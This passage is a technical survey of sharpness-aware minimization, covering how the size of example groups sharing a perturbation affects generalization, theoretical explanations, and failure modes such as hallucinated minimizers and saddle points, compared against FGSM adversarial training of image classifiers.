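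Moving away from a high-loss point is not enough by itself to outperform SAM. When Chen and Zhou added the gradient at the current weights to LSAM's sum, the update pointed roughly away from the point the ascent reached. With four ascent steps, this variant's accuracy was 80.41%, slightly below SAM's.

Extra ascent steps barely helped even XSAM. Going from one step to two added 0.17 points, and going to four added 0.10, which is within the variation between runs. One-step XSAM did better than four-step SAM while using two gradient passes per update instead of five.

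## Should the perturbation be computed per example or per batch?

In SAM, test accuracy improves when fewer examples share a perturbation, but using small groups makes training much slower on a single device. In adversarial training, the choice depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can tailor the change to each image, training should use a separate perturbation for each one, and FGSM computes all of these in one backward pass.

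### Three versions of SAM

Write L for the loss on the whole training set, L_B for the loss on the current batch B, L_G for the loss on a group G of m examples within the batch, and η for the learning rate. The three versions differ only in which gradient sets the perturbation:

> n-SAM: w ← w − η ∇L_B( w + ρ ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖ )
>
> mini-batch SAM: w ← w − η ∇L_B( w + ρ ∇L_B(w)/‖∇L_B(w)‖ )
>
> m-SAM: w ← w − η × average over groups G of ∇L_G( w + ρ ∇L_G(w)/‖∇L_G(w)‖ )

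n-SAM follows the objective that Foret and colleagues derived, but it requires far too much computation for normal use. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and batches of 128, each update would need 391 gradient passes for the ascent step alone. The usual algorithm is mini-batch SAM, which is m-SAM with m equal to the batch size.

Papers use the letter m in conflicting ways. Here, as in most papers, it is the number of examples that share a perturbation. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2023) use it in *mSAM* for the number of groups in a batch. Splitting a batch of 128 into groups of eight gives m = 8 in the first convention and m = 16 in the second, so a report that SAM improves as m falls in the first convention means the same thing as a report that it improves as m rises in the second. The name 1-SAM can also mean either a separate perturbation for each example in a larger batch or ordinary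 SAM with a batch size of one.

### Opposing gradients cancel

Suppose a batch has two examples with weight gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and ρ = 0.1. The mean gradient is (0, 1), so mini-batch SAM shifts the weights by (0, 0.1), and the mean loss rises by 0.1 to first order. With m = 1, the examples get separate perturbations of about (0.095, 0.032) and (−0.095, 0.032). Each loss rises by 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.316 to first order, and so does the mean.

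The first weight affects both losses strongly but in opposite directions. Its effects cancel in the mean gradient, so the shared perturbation doesn't change that weight. Because SAM's update reflects curvature only along the perturbation, mini-batch SAM in this case misses curvature along the first weight.

Splitting a group cannot lower the average worst-case loss, because the old shared perturbation is still available to each part. So for fixed weights and ρ, m-sharpness does not decrease as m falls.

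The effect of group size is another reason Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubt the theorem that motivates SAM. Extending the theorem to m-SAM makes its bound even looser. By that bound, n-SAM should do better than m-SAM with groups of 128, but they found the opposite in training.

### Why several GPUs give m-SAM for free

When several GPUs train one network, each holds a copy of the weights and processes its own share of the batch. Each GPU can compute a gradient on its share, shift its own copy of the weights, and compute a second gradient at the shifted weights without communicating with the others. The GPUs then average only the second gradients, just as they average gradients in ordinary training. With a batch of 1,024 on eight GPUs, the result is m-SAM with m = 128. Using one perturbation for the whole batch would require an extra round of communication to average the first gradients.

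Foret and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks this way on eight GPUs, so the original SAM results on CIFAR come from m-SAM. They recommend spreading the batch over several devices to get the full benefit. The number of devices then determines m, so the same training recipe can give different test accuracy on different hardware. Behdin and colleagues instead tune the group size, and their implementation allows any group size on one or several devices.

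On one device, the groups have to run one after another. A batch of 128 with m = 8 takes 32 small gradient passes instead of two large ones. The total number of examples processed is the same, but small passes leave much of a GPU idle. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, measured both accuracy and time for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

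| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n-SAM | 78.15 ± 0.19 | not reported |
| Mini-batch SAM | 78.90 ± 0.27 | 13.6 |
| m-SAM, m = 64 | 79.35 ± 0.11 | 26.4 |
| m-SAM, m = 32 | 80.02 ± 0.06 | 49.9 |
| m-SAM, m = 16 | 80.47 ± 0.09 | 92.2 |
| m-SAM, m = 8 | 80.72 ± 0.12 | 175.5 |

Each halving of the group size m nearly doubles the time. Behdin and colleagues state that their implementation does not add much overhead. Both claims may be right, since a small group can keep a GPU busy if the network is large, but not if it is a ResNet-18 on small images.

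### How much small groups help

Luo and colleagues reached 78.91% with SGD on the same network and dataset, using twice as many epochs. In these experiments, then, mini-batch SAM gave no improvement over SGD, n-SAM did slightly worse than SGD, and the whole benefit came from making the groups smaller, which added 1.8 points between the full batch and groups of eight. The best multi-step method in Chen and Zhou's comparison, which also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, improved on SAM by only 0.5 points.

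Andriushchenko and Flammarion found similar evidence when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with batches of 128. Mini-batch SAM clearly lowered the test error, while n-SAM made little difference. They also found that SAM with large batches generalizes less well unless the batch is split into smaller groups.

Foret and colleagues varied both ρ and m when training a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, and smaller m tended to give lower test error. This suggests that raising ρ is not a full substitute for using smaller groups, although smaller groups do face a stronger perturbation at the same ρ, as in the two-gradient example. They also used m-sharpness to predict the gap between training and test performance in two public collections of networks, and the predictions improved as m fell.

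### Two explanations that failed

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two plausible explanations. One is that a single ascent step solves the inner maximization better for fewer examples, because their loss may be a simpler function than the average over many. A single step does tend to miss more of the available increase in loss at larger m. If this were the reason, a more accurate search should give large groups the same benefit, but ten-step SAM did not noticeably improve test error with groups of 256 or four.

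The other explanation involves batch normalization, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over the batch. Computing these statistics on fewer examples adds noise, which is known to improve generalization by itself. In m-SAM each group passes through the network separately and so has its own statistics. To remove this effect, Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched to group normalization, which treats each example independently. With batches of 256, groups of four still did significantly better than one group of 256 on both CIFAR datasets.

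### A bias toward sparse solutions

They concluded that small m changes which of the possible solutions training finds. A training method's tendency to end at some solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. Andriushchenko and Flammarion worked it out for a diagonal linear network, which predicts a number from the inputs x as

> β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

where the u's and v's are the weights. The task is sparse regression, in which only a few of the inputs matter and there are far fewer examples than inputs.

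At a solution with zero training loss, every example's gradient is zero. Without normalization, SAM's ascent step then doesn't move the weights, so every such solution also minimizes SAM's loss, whatever the value of m. Any difference in test error must come from the path training takes.

Earlier work had shown that gradient descent finds solutions in which most of the β's are close to zero when the initial weights are small, which suits a sparse problem, but spreads the prediction over many inputs when they are large. According to the theorem, SAM has the same effect as starting from smaller weights, and the effect is typically much stronger when each example gets its own perturbation (1-SAM) than when all n examples share one (n-SAM). The reduction depends on ρ and on the training loss accumulated over the run, and its exponent is about n times larger for 1-SAM. With 100 examples, if 1-SAM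 reduces the effective starting size by 39%, n-SAM reduces it by only about 0.5%. In a simulation, n-SAM did about as well as ordinary training, while 1-SAM generalized clearly better.

The proof assumes infinitely small learning rates, a small ρ and convergence to zero loss. It analyzes updates that use every training example and omit SAM's normalization. The advantage also depends on the true solution being sparse. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 12 data points, SAM produced simpler functions than ordinary training, but 1-SAM and n-SAM hardly differed.

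### Largest eigenvalue or trace

Wen and colleagues study how SAM behaves once the training loss is almost zero. If the minima form a connected surface, the weights can still drift slowly along it. With full-batch gradients, they drift toward minima where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is smaller. With a batch size of one, they drift toward minima where the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, is smaller.

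The two vectors from before show where the difference comes from. Let (3, 1) and (−3, 1) now be the gradients of the network's output for two examples, and let the loss be half the squared error. At weights that fit both examples exactly, the Hessians of the two losses are

> [9 3; 3 1] and [9 −3; −3 1]

with rows separated by semicolons. Each has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 10. Their average is [9 0; 0 1], with eigenvalues 9 and 1. Full-batch SAM works on the 9, while one-example SAM works on the average of the two 10s, which is the trace of the averaged Hessian. One-example SAM therefore also flattens the second direction, which full-batch SAM ignores.

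If n-SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue but barely improves test error, that eigenvalue is probably not the right measure of flatness. The trace looks more promising, but random perturbations of the weights also penalize the trace and hardly help. One likely reason is that they penalize it far too weakly. At a minimum of the loss, a random perturbation of length ρ raises the loss by about ρ²/(2D) times the trace, where D is the number of weights, while worst-case perturbations for single examples raise it by ρ²/2 times the trace. In a network with ten million weights, a random perturbation would have to be about 3,000 times longer to have the same effect, and at that length the approximation would no longer hold.

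Both results require a very small learning rate and a very small ρ. The one-example result also requires a single numerical output and a loss that is lowest when the output equals the label. Squared error meets this loss condition, but the cross-entropy loss used for most classifiers does not, because it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct label.

Neither result covers the batch sizes people use in practice. The proofs rely on each gradient aligning with the top eigenvector of the corresponding Hessian. Wen and colleagues give an example with two quadratic losses, one per batch, whose Hessians have different top eigenvectors. No setting of the weights aligns both gradients with their top eigenvectors at once.

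### A penalty on gradient variance

Luo and colleagues cover every group size, and their result is simplest for unnormalized SAM, which shifts the weights by ρg instead of ρg/‖g‖. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian for one group. After the shift, the gradient is approximately

> g + ρHg

This is the gradient of the group's loss plus (ρ/2)‖g‖², because the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg. Averaged over groups, the penalty is ρ/2 times the mean squared length of the group gradients. That mean equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the group gradients, and the variance falls in proportion to 1/m. To first order in ρ, m-SAM therefore minimizes

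> L(w) + (ρ/2) ‖∇L(w)‖² + (ρ/(2m)) tr V(w)

where V is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and its trace is their total variance. In n-SAM the last term is missing.

For the gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the squared length of the mean gradient is 1 and the variance is 9. With m = 1, the total penalty is (ρ/2)(1 + 9), ten times the n-SAM penalty. Reducing m from 128 to 8 multiplies the weight on the variance by 16.

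Training with small batches would give the same penalty as m-SAM with small groups, but the updates would be noisier. m-SAM can keep the batch large while the groups are small. With m = 8 and a batch of 128, the penalty is the same as with batches of eight, but the variance of the updates is a sixteenth as large.

The derivation assumes independent examples and a smooth loss, and its error shrinks with the learning rate and with ρ². Normalized SAM has no such simple formula. Its penalty is ρ times the average length of the group gradient, and that average lies between ‖∇L‖ and √(‖∇L‖² + tr V/m). Luo and colleagues prove that this penalty grows steadily as m falls if the gradients of single examples follow a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian. Normalization made little difference to their results. At m = 8, SAM reached 80.66% on CIFAR-100 without normalization and 80.72% with it.

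In another experiment, training started from a deliberately bad minimum, with a learning rate too low for SGD to escape easily. With smaller m, the gradient variance was lower and the network left the minimum sooner.

Near a minimum, the covariance V approximately equals the Hessian for losses such as cross-entropy. Penalizing the variance therefore approximately penalizes the Hessian's trace, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' result for single examples. But the two analyses apply at different stages of training. Once the network fits every example exactly, all the gradients are zero and Luo and colleagues' variance term disappears. The drift that Wen and colleagues describe is smaller, proportional to ρ² instead of ρ, but continues after that point.

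### Stability and balance

Behdin and colleagues start from the fact that gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate η. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. Unnormalized SAM replaces λ in this condition with λ + ρλ². If each group of examples has its own perturbation, the λ² becomes the average of the groups' squared curvatures, which is larger than λ² whenever those curvatures differ.

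With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, gradient descent can settle at curvatures up to 20, and SAM with a shared perturbation can settle at curvatures up to about 12.4. If half the groups have curvature 2λ and the other half have none, separate perturbations lower the limit on the average curvature λ to 10. The full analysis also covers gradient noise, but it assumes the noise is largest in the directions of largest curvature. It rules out some minima but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones training reaches. In Behdin and colleagues' experiments, SAM with smaller groups consistently beat ordinary SAM on image and language tasks.

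Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, analyze SAM through the balance between two groups of weights, x and y, rather than through sharpness. In the models they consider, the two groups are multiplied together, so doubling x and halving y leaves their product unchanged. They measure balance as (‖x‖² − ‖y‖²)/2. With a very small learning rate, SGD leaves this number unchanged, while SAM pushes it toward zero. The gradient for x is proportional to y and vice versa, so the larger group tends to have the smaller gradient, and SAM's perturbation turns this difference into an update that reduces the imbalance.

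The correction is stronger when the gradients are noisier, so it should favor small groups. Li and colleagues state that their analysis extends to m-sharpness. This explanation has the advantage of applying at any batch size and throughout training, not just near a minimum. But balanced weights mainly make a network easier to optimize, and it is less clear why they should lower the test error once the training loss is near zero.

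### A flatter network with a higher test error

Several of these accounts assume that flatter minima generalize better. But in the case mentioned earlier, SAM with batches of 1,024 found a flatter minimum than SGD with batches of 128 and still had a higher test error. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 28.31% for SAM and 25.06% for SGD, although both networks fit the training data perfectly and used the same weight decay. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured sharpness with m = 128, which weakens the defense that the counterexamples use the wrong m. They also tried many values of ρ, and none ranked all the networks correctly.

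Sharpness ranked SAM and SGD correctly when both used the same batch size. It seems more useful for comparing similar training runs than for predicting test error in general.

Even with a separate perturbation for each example (m = 1), two linear classifiers with the same margins on the training data are equally sharp, however differently they treat new data. A linear classifier with label y = 1 or −1 is right when its margin, y(w·x), is positive, and moving the weights by ρ can lower this margin by at most ρ‖x‖. This limit does not depend on w, so the 1-sharpness depends on the weights only through the training margins.

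### Approximating small groups

Computing a separate perturbation for each small group of examples is slow on a single device, so some methods use one perturbation per batch, designed to approximate the separate ones. The 2021 paper *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* proposed delta-SAM, which weights the examples in a batch differently when computing the shared perturbation. The weights come from an analysis of how to approximate separate perturbations. Delta-SAM improved results on language-understanding tasks.

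Reweighted SAM (RW-SAM), which Luo and colleagues derived from their variance penalty, gives more weight to examples with large gradients. The weight of example i is proportional to

> exp( λ‖gᵢ‖ )

where gᵢ is the example's gradient and λ controls how much the weights differ. At λ = 0, all the weights are equal and the method is mini-batch SAM.

Computing each ‖gᵢ‖ exactly would take a lot of computation, so RW-SAM estimates it from losses alone. It changes every weight by a tiny amount δ, up or down at random, and measures how much each example's loss changes. If z is the vector of random signs, the change divided by δ is about gᵢ·z. For the gradient (3, 1), gᵢ·z is 4 or −4 if the two signs agree and 2 or −2 if they differ. Its square averages (16 + 4)/2 = 10, which equals ‖gᵢ‖². RW-SAM uses a single random z per batch, so the estimates are rough, but one extra forward pass provides them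 for all the examples. Luo and colleagues put the extra computation at about a sixth of SAM's.

| Network and dataset | SAM accuracy (%) | RW-SAM accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.99 ± 0.07 | 96.24 ± 0.05 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.90 ± 0.27 | 79.31 ± 0.28 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.25 ± 0.07 | 83.52 ± 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77.16 ± 0.04 | 77.37 ± 0.05 |

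RW-SAM's gains are small but consistent. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it did about as well as m-SAM with m = 64 and took 15.2 seconds per epoch instead of 26.4. But it gained only 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for m-SAM with m = 8.

The two-gradient example suggests why. The gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have the same length, so RW-SAM weights them equally and computes the same shared perturbation as before, (0, 0.1). Reweighting helps when a few examples have much larger gradients than the rest, but gradients of equal length can still cancel.

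RW-SAM had its largest advantage with wrong labels, which tend to produce large gradients. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were noisy, it reached 53.17% accuracy, compared with 37.69% for SAM and 46.53% for SGD. Foret and colleagues reported 77.9% for SAM at the same noise level with a different network and training setup, so how much SAM helps with noisy labels evidently depends on such details.

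### One perturbation for all images

Adversarial training can also share a perturbation, by looking for a single pattern that raises the average loss when added to every image:

> minimize over w: max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of [ the average over examples (x, y) of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

This objective swaps the maximum and the average in the usual one, so it is the input-space counterpart of n-SAM. Single patterns that raise the loss on many inputs are called universal perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced universal adversarial training in 2018, found patterns that lowered the ImageNet accuracy of several networks to below 20%.

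This training method keeps one perturbation throughout and improves it a little with each batch instead of starting again each time. Alternating between updating the perturbation and the weights takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. A faster version updates both from the same backward pass and adds almost no computation.

Training with one perturbation shared across the batch protects against an attacker who must choose the perturbation before seeing the images, for example by putting a patterned film over a camera lens. It does not guarantee protection against an attacker who can adapt to each image. Suppose two images have input gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and ε = 0.1. To first order, no shared perturbation raises their average loss, because the gradients cancel, while FGSM perturbs the images separately and raises each loss by 0.3.

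Robustness to per-example perturbations does carry over to shared ones, because a network with a low loss under the worst perturbation of each image also has a low average loss under any shared pattern of the same size. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect is therefore safer training with per-example perturbations, as long as the single step keeps finding harmful ones.

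## Can SAM's single step fail as FGSM's does?

Apparently no published report describes SAM training suddenly collapsing the way FGSM training does, though this does not prove that it cannot. Documented failures of SAM include stopping at weights that do not minimize the loss, getting stuck near saddle points, and bouncing from one side of a minimum to the other. The first most resembles the failure of FGSM training, because in both the ascent step passes over a peak and ends where the loss is low.

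### Stopping at weights that are not a minimum

SAM's ascent step moves the weights from w to w⁺. If the gradient at w⁺ is zero, SAM stops, even if ordinary gradient descent could still lower the loss at w. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) calls w a hallucinated minimizer if the gradient is zero at w⁺ but not at w, and no small change to w would lower the loss at w⁺.

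A loss with one weight shows how this happens. Let

> L(w) = 1 − cos w

This loss has minima at 0 and 6.28 and a peak at 3.14. Suppose ρ = 3.6 and training starts at w = 5, where gradient descent would increase w toward the minimum at 6.28. SAM's ascent step goes from 5 down to 1.4, on the far side of the peak, where the slope has the opposite sign. SAM therefore decreases w until it reaches 3.6. From there the ascent step ends at the minimum at 0, where the gradient is zero, so training stops. The loss at w = 3.6 is 1.90, close to the maximum of 2.

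An exact inner maximization could not cause this, because the highest loss within distance ρ is never below the loss at the current weights. It also cannot happen with a convex loss, because a step of length ρ along the gradient then raises the loss by at least ρ‖∇L‖. Park and colleagues prove that hallucinated minimizers exist for a range of radii whenever a smooth loss has a global minimum and an isolated local maximum. The range includes radii at least as large as the distance between the two, as in the example. They also give conditions under which full-batch SAM converges to such points from nearby.

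A clear case occurred in a two-layer network trained on MNIST with full-batch gradients and ρ = 1.8. The gradient had length 0.063 at the final weights but only 5 × 10⁻⁹ at the shifted weights. When the weights were moved 0.1 in a random direction and training continued, SAM returned to the same region. In 80 runs at each of several values of ρ, every run with ρ = 1.0 reached almost zero training loss, but many runs with larger ρ got stuck at a higher loss and had poor test accuracy.

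A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, again with full-batch gradients, had similar symptoms:

| ρ | Loss at the weights | Loss after the ascent step | Gradient length at the weights | Gradient length after the ascent step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.944 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.132 | 0.011 | 4.034 | 0.134 |
| 2.0 | 0.828 | 0.014 | 13.722 | 0.123 |

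At every nonzero radius, the ascent step lowered the loss it was meant to raise. This resembles the behavior of a collapsed FGSM-trained network that classifies attacked images better than clean ones. The evidence is weaker than on MNIST, though, because the gradient after the ascent step is small but not close to zero.

The remedy is to train with SGD for the first 10% of the run and then switch to SAM. Park and colleagues reason that hallucinated minimizers lie near peaks of the loss, which training is most likely to encounter early. On MNIST, the switch removed the failures at all the radii they tried. On CIFAR-100 with ordinary mini-batches, it made training more stable at large radii. But SAM did best at ρ = 0.3 with or without the switch, and there the switch raised accuracy only from 77.05% to 77.49%. Tuning ρ in the usual way therefore probably avoids most of the problem. FGSM training,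 by contrast, collapses at a radius the attacker sets, and it loses robustness it already had.

### Getting stuck near a saddle point

At a saddle point, the gradient is zero and the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Gradient descent moves away along the downward directions. *Stability Analysis of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) shows that SAM can instead move toward the saddle.

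Their analysis uses unnormalized SAM. Let u be the distance from the saddle along a direction in which the Hessian has eigenvalue λ. The gradient at u is λu, the ascent step moves to u + ρλu, and the gradient there is

> (λ + ρλ²) u

If λ is negative, gradient descent increases the distance. SAM decreases it when λ + ρλ² is positive, that is, when ρ > 1/|λ|. For the loss x² − y², the eigenvalue along y is −2, so with ρ = 1, λ + ρλ² is −2 + 4 = 2 and the saddle attracts the weights. Starting from (−3, −0.01), gradient descent escaped the saddle but SAM did not.

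Standard SAM always takes an ascent step of length ρ, which corresponds to an unnormalized radius of ρ/‖g‖, where g is the gradient. Near a saddle g is small, so this radius is large and the condition is easy to meet. On the Beale function, a standard optimization problem with two variables, gradient descent reached the global minimum, while SAM got stuck at the saddle point, where its ascent step kept crossing from one side to the other.

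Mini-batch noise helps SAM escape saddle points, but Kim and colleagues prove that SAM still escapes more slowly than SGD. *An SDE for Modeling SAM* (2023) independently reached the same conclusion. It reports that a saddle attracted full-batch SAM even from a starting point chosen to favor escape, while noisy versions escaped slowly. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend higher momentum and larger batches, although larger batches might need m-SAM's small groups to generalize as well as smaller ones.

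Two other studies argue that SAM is good at escaping saddle points. According to *SSE-SAM* (2024), SAM moves further than SGD along the direction of most negative curvature. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that training with a large ρ led to points where the loss on rare classes had little negative curvature. The formula above may partly explain the disagreement. SAM multiplies the gradient along each direction by 1 + ρλ, which is −3 if λ = −2 and ρ = 2. SAM then moves three times as far as gradient descent, but toward the saddle. Still, the measurements on rare classes suggest that saddle points do not usually trap SAM in practical training.

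### Bouncing across a ravine

SAM also has trouble settling at an ordinary minimum, because its ascent step doesn't shrink as the gradient does. For the loss λw²/2, where λ is the curvature, the update with learning rate η is

> w ← w − ηλ( w + ρ sign(w) )

This update turns w into −w when |w| = ηλρ/(2 − ηλ). With λ = 10, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the weight ends up jumping between 0.05 and −0.05. *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Bartlett, Long and Bousquet, 2022) shows that for quadratic losses with many weights, SAM ends up moving back and forth across the minimum along the direction of greatest curvature.

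The bouncing may be useful. Suppose the curvature varies along the ravine, so that the loss is λ(z)w²/2, where z is the position along it. At the bottom of the ravine, w is zero, so the gradient with respect to z is also zero and gradient descent doesn't change z. In the example above, SAM computes its gradients at w = 0.1 and w = −0.1. At both points, following the negative gradient moves z toward smaller λ, so SAM drifts toward a wider part of the ravine.

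However, SAM with a constant radius ρ does not converge exactly. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (Si and Yun, 2023) gives examples in which the gradient cannot reach zero. *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Adly and Le, 2026) shows that, for a one-dimensional quadratic of curvature λ and a learning rate of 1/λ, the length of the gradient settles at λρ, which is 0.5 in the example.

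Their remedy is to shorten the ascent step near a minimum. In standard SAM, the step's length becomes the smaller of ρ and θ‖∇L‖/λ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and λ is now an upper bound on the curvature. They prove that the gradient then goes to zero with full-batch training. Nobody knows such a bound for a large network, but they suggest testing instead whether the gradient changes by at most θ times the gradient's length during the ascent step. SAM already computes the two gradients this requires.

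Shortening the step probably would not help a neural network. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-variable test problem, standard SAM still had a gradient of length 0.003 after about 800,000 gradient computations, but its loss was only 0.000000006 above the minimum. A shorter step would also stop the bouncing, and therefore the drift toward wider minima.

### Reducing the wrong kind of sharpness

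SAM can also reduce sharpness without improving the network. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Spurious Sharpness Minimization Broadens Applicability of SAM*, found that SAM often makes language models worse, even with twice the computation. In these models, it mainly changes the statistics of the logits (the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities) rather than smoothing the function the network computes. For example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as a network becomes more confident, so confidence alone can make a minimum look flatter.

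Singh and colleagues' alternative, Functional SAM, reduces curvature only through changes to the function the network computes. Rescaling the perturbation (preconditioning) gave further gains. With equal numbers of steps, they improved on both SAM and AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, including at the billion-parameter scale.

In this failure, as in catastrophic overfitting, training can lower its objective without achieving the intended goal. But this failure comes from the kind of sharpness that SAM penalizes, so a more exact inner maximization would not necessarily fix it.

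### Why is a missed maximum less harmful?

SAM's single step becomes less accurate during training. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *CR-SAM*, divided the increase in loss from one ascent step by the increase from 20 steps, averaged over 5,000 training examples. This ratio fell steadily on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a marked drop late in training. The single step also becomes less accurate when FGSM training collapses, but SAM still reached higher test accuracy than SGD in all of their experiments.

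One reason SAM's single step doesn't fail as FGSM's does is that nobody attacks the weights after training. This follows from how people use the two methods, but it doesn't explain why SAM avoids bad weights during training.

The consequences of an ineffective step also differ. FGSM training loses its robustness, whereas SAM reduces to SGD, which usually lowers accuracy by only a point or two. Wu and colleagues make the related point that near convergence, the first-order sharpness that SAM penalizes goes to zero and SAM behaves like standard training. The inference that SAM fails more gently is fairly safe when the step is merely ineffective, but not at a hallucinated minimizer, where the step is actively misleading.

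The evidence is mostly against the idea that sharing a perturbation protects SAM. The argument for it is that a network can bend its loss differently around each image, but a shared weight perturbation has to work for a whole batch. If this protected SAM, separate perturbations for each example should make it less reliable, yet *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) describes this version as the one with the largest gains in practice. Park and colleagues also found hallucinated minimizers in full-batch training, where all the examples share one perturbation.

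The explanation with the most experimental support is that the single step helps whether or not it finds the maximum. More ascent steps find a higher loss but hardly improve test accuracy. Even a random direction helps. On CIFAR-100, Tiwary and Aananth reached 82.3% with random perturbations, compared with 83.5% for SAM and the 81.2% that Foret and colleagues reported for SGD.

It also matters which batch the perturbation comes from. *SAMPa* (2024) tested a version of SAM that computes the ascent gradient on one batch and the update gradient on another. Both batches estimate the uphill direction of the same training loss, so the change should matter little if SAM works by maximizing that loss. Instead, it removed the whole benefit:

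| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | SGD | SAM, same batch | SAM, different batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-56 | 94.20 | 94.26 | 93.97 |
| WideResNet | 95.71 | 95.98 | 95.50 |
| VGG19 | 94.76 | 95.05 | 94.48 |

Friendly SAM makes use of this by subtracting an estimate of the full training-set gradient from the perturbation and keeping only the part specific to the batch, as *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* describes. These results are consistent with SAM's poor performance when it uses one perturbation for the whole training set. They show that SAM's benefit doesn't depend on finding the worst weights, but not that SAM is immune to a sudden collapse.

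### Do the FGSM remedies carry over?

Random SAM (R-SAM) borrows the random start from FGSM training. In Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022), *Random Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, each ascent step begins with Gaussian noise δ₀, scaled to the size of each convolution filter's weights. The method computes the gradient g at the noisy weights and then shifts the original weights to

> w + ρ (δ₀ + λg) / ‖δ₀ + λg‖

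λ sets the balance between the noise and the gradient. The update uses the gradient at this point, so R-SAM needs no more gradient passes than SAM.

In FGSM training, the random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation. R-SAM always rescales the perturbation to length ρ, so its random start can't help in this way. Liu and colleagues argue that noise smooths the loss and makes the gradient more stable. In a trained network, noise let the ascent step reach a higher loss at large radii but made little difference up to ρ = 0.2, so any gain at small radii may come from the noise itself.

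The gains were modest but consistent. A WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 84.6% with SAM to 85.2%, and a ViT-B-16 vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 79.8% to 80.7%. The transformer reached 74.7% with AdamW alone.

CR-SAM, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, penalizes curvature directly, as GradAlign does for FGSM training. It uses the loss at three points along the gradient direction v:

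> second difference: L(w + ρv) + L(w − ρv) − 2L(w)
>
> first difference: L(w + ρv) − L(w − ρv)

The second difference measures curvature, and the first difference measures slope. CR-SAM adds the logarithms of both to SAM's loss, with a larger weight on the curvature term. This reduces curvature relative to slope, which should make a single step more accurate. When ELLE's third point lies halfway between the other two, the second difference is −2 times the quantity that ELLE squares in adversarial training. CR-SAM needs extra gradients, but training is almost as fast as with SAM if the hardware can compute them in parallel.

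Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet:

| Accuracy (%) | Standard training | SAM | R-SAM | CR-SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.94 | 76.48 | 76.89 | 77.64 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.81 | 78.64 | 78.71 | 79.12 |
| ViT-S/32 | 68.40 | 70.23 | 70.39 | 71.68 |
| ViT-B/32 | 71.25 | 73.51 | 74.06 | 75.28 |

CR-SAM improves on SAM by 0.5 to 1.8 points, more than R-SAM does. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it also lowered the ratio of the Hessian's trace to the gradient's length from 1,194 with SAM to 885. A more accurate ascent step may have caused the improvement, but penalizing curvature could help generalization on its own.

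Other methods match the gradients or losses at SAM's two points. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (Zhuang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) introduces GSAM, which aims to reduce the difference between the losses at w⁺ and w. GSAM splits the gradient at w into parts parallel and perpendicular to the gradient at w⁺. Moving the weights along the perpendicular part raises the loss at w but, to first order, leaves the loss at w⁺ unchanged, so the difference shrinks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with ViT-B-16, GSAM reached 80.8%, about the same as R-SAM, and combining the two gave 81.2%.

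*Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (2024) changes only the length of the perturbed gradient, rescaling it to match the original gradient. This makes training more stable when the two lengths differ greatly. All of these methods somewhat improve SAM, which already works, and none fixes a collapse comparable to that of FGSM training.

### Measuring alignment at no extra cost

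SAM computes the gradient at both ends of its ascent step, so finding the cosine between the two gradients requires no extra gradient pass. This cosine is the weight-space counterpart of PertAlign, which compares the input gradients before and after the attack.

High alignment is a good sign in FGSM training, but not necessarily in SAM. If SAM's two gradients were identical, its update would be the same as SGD's. In the multi-step experiments on CIFAR-10, SAM still improved test accuracy even though the cosine was below 0.5.

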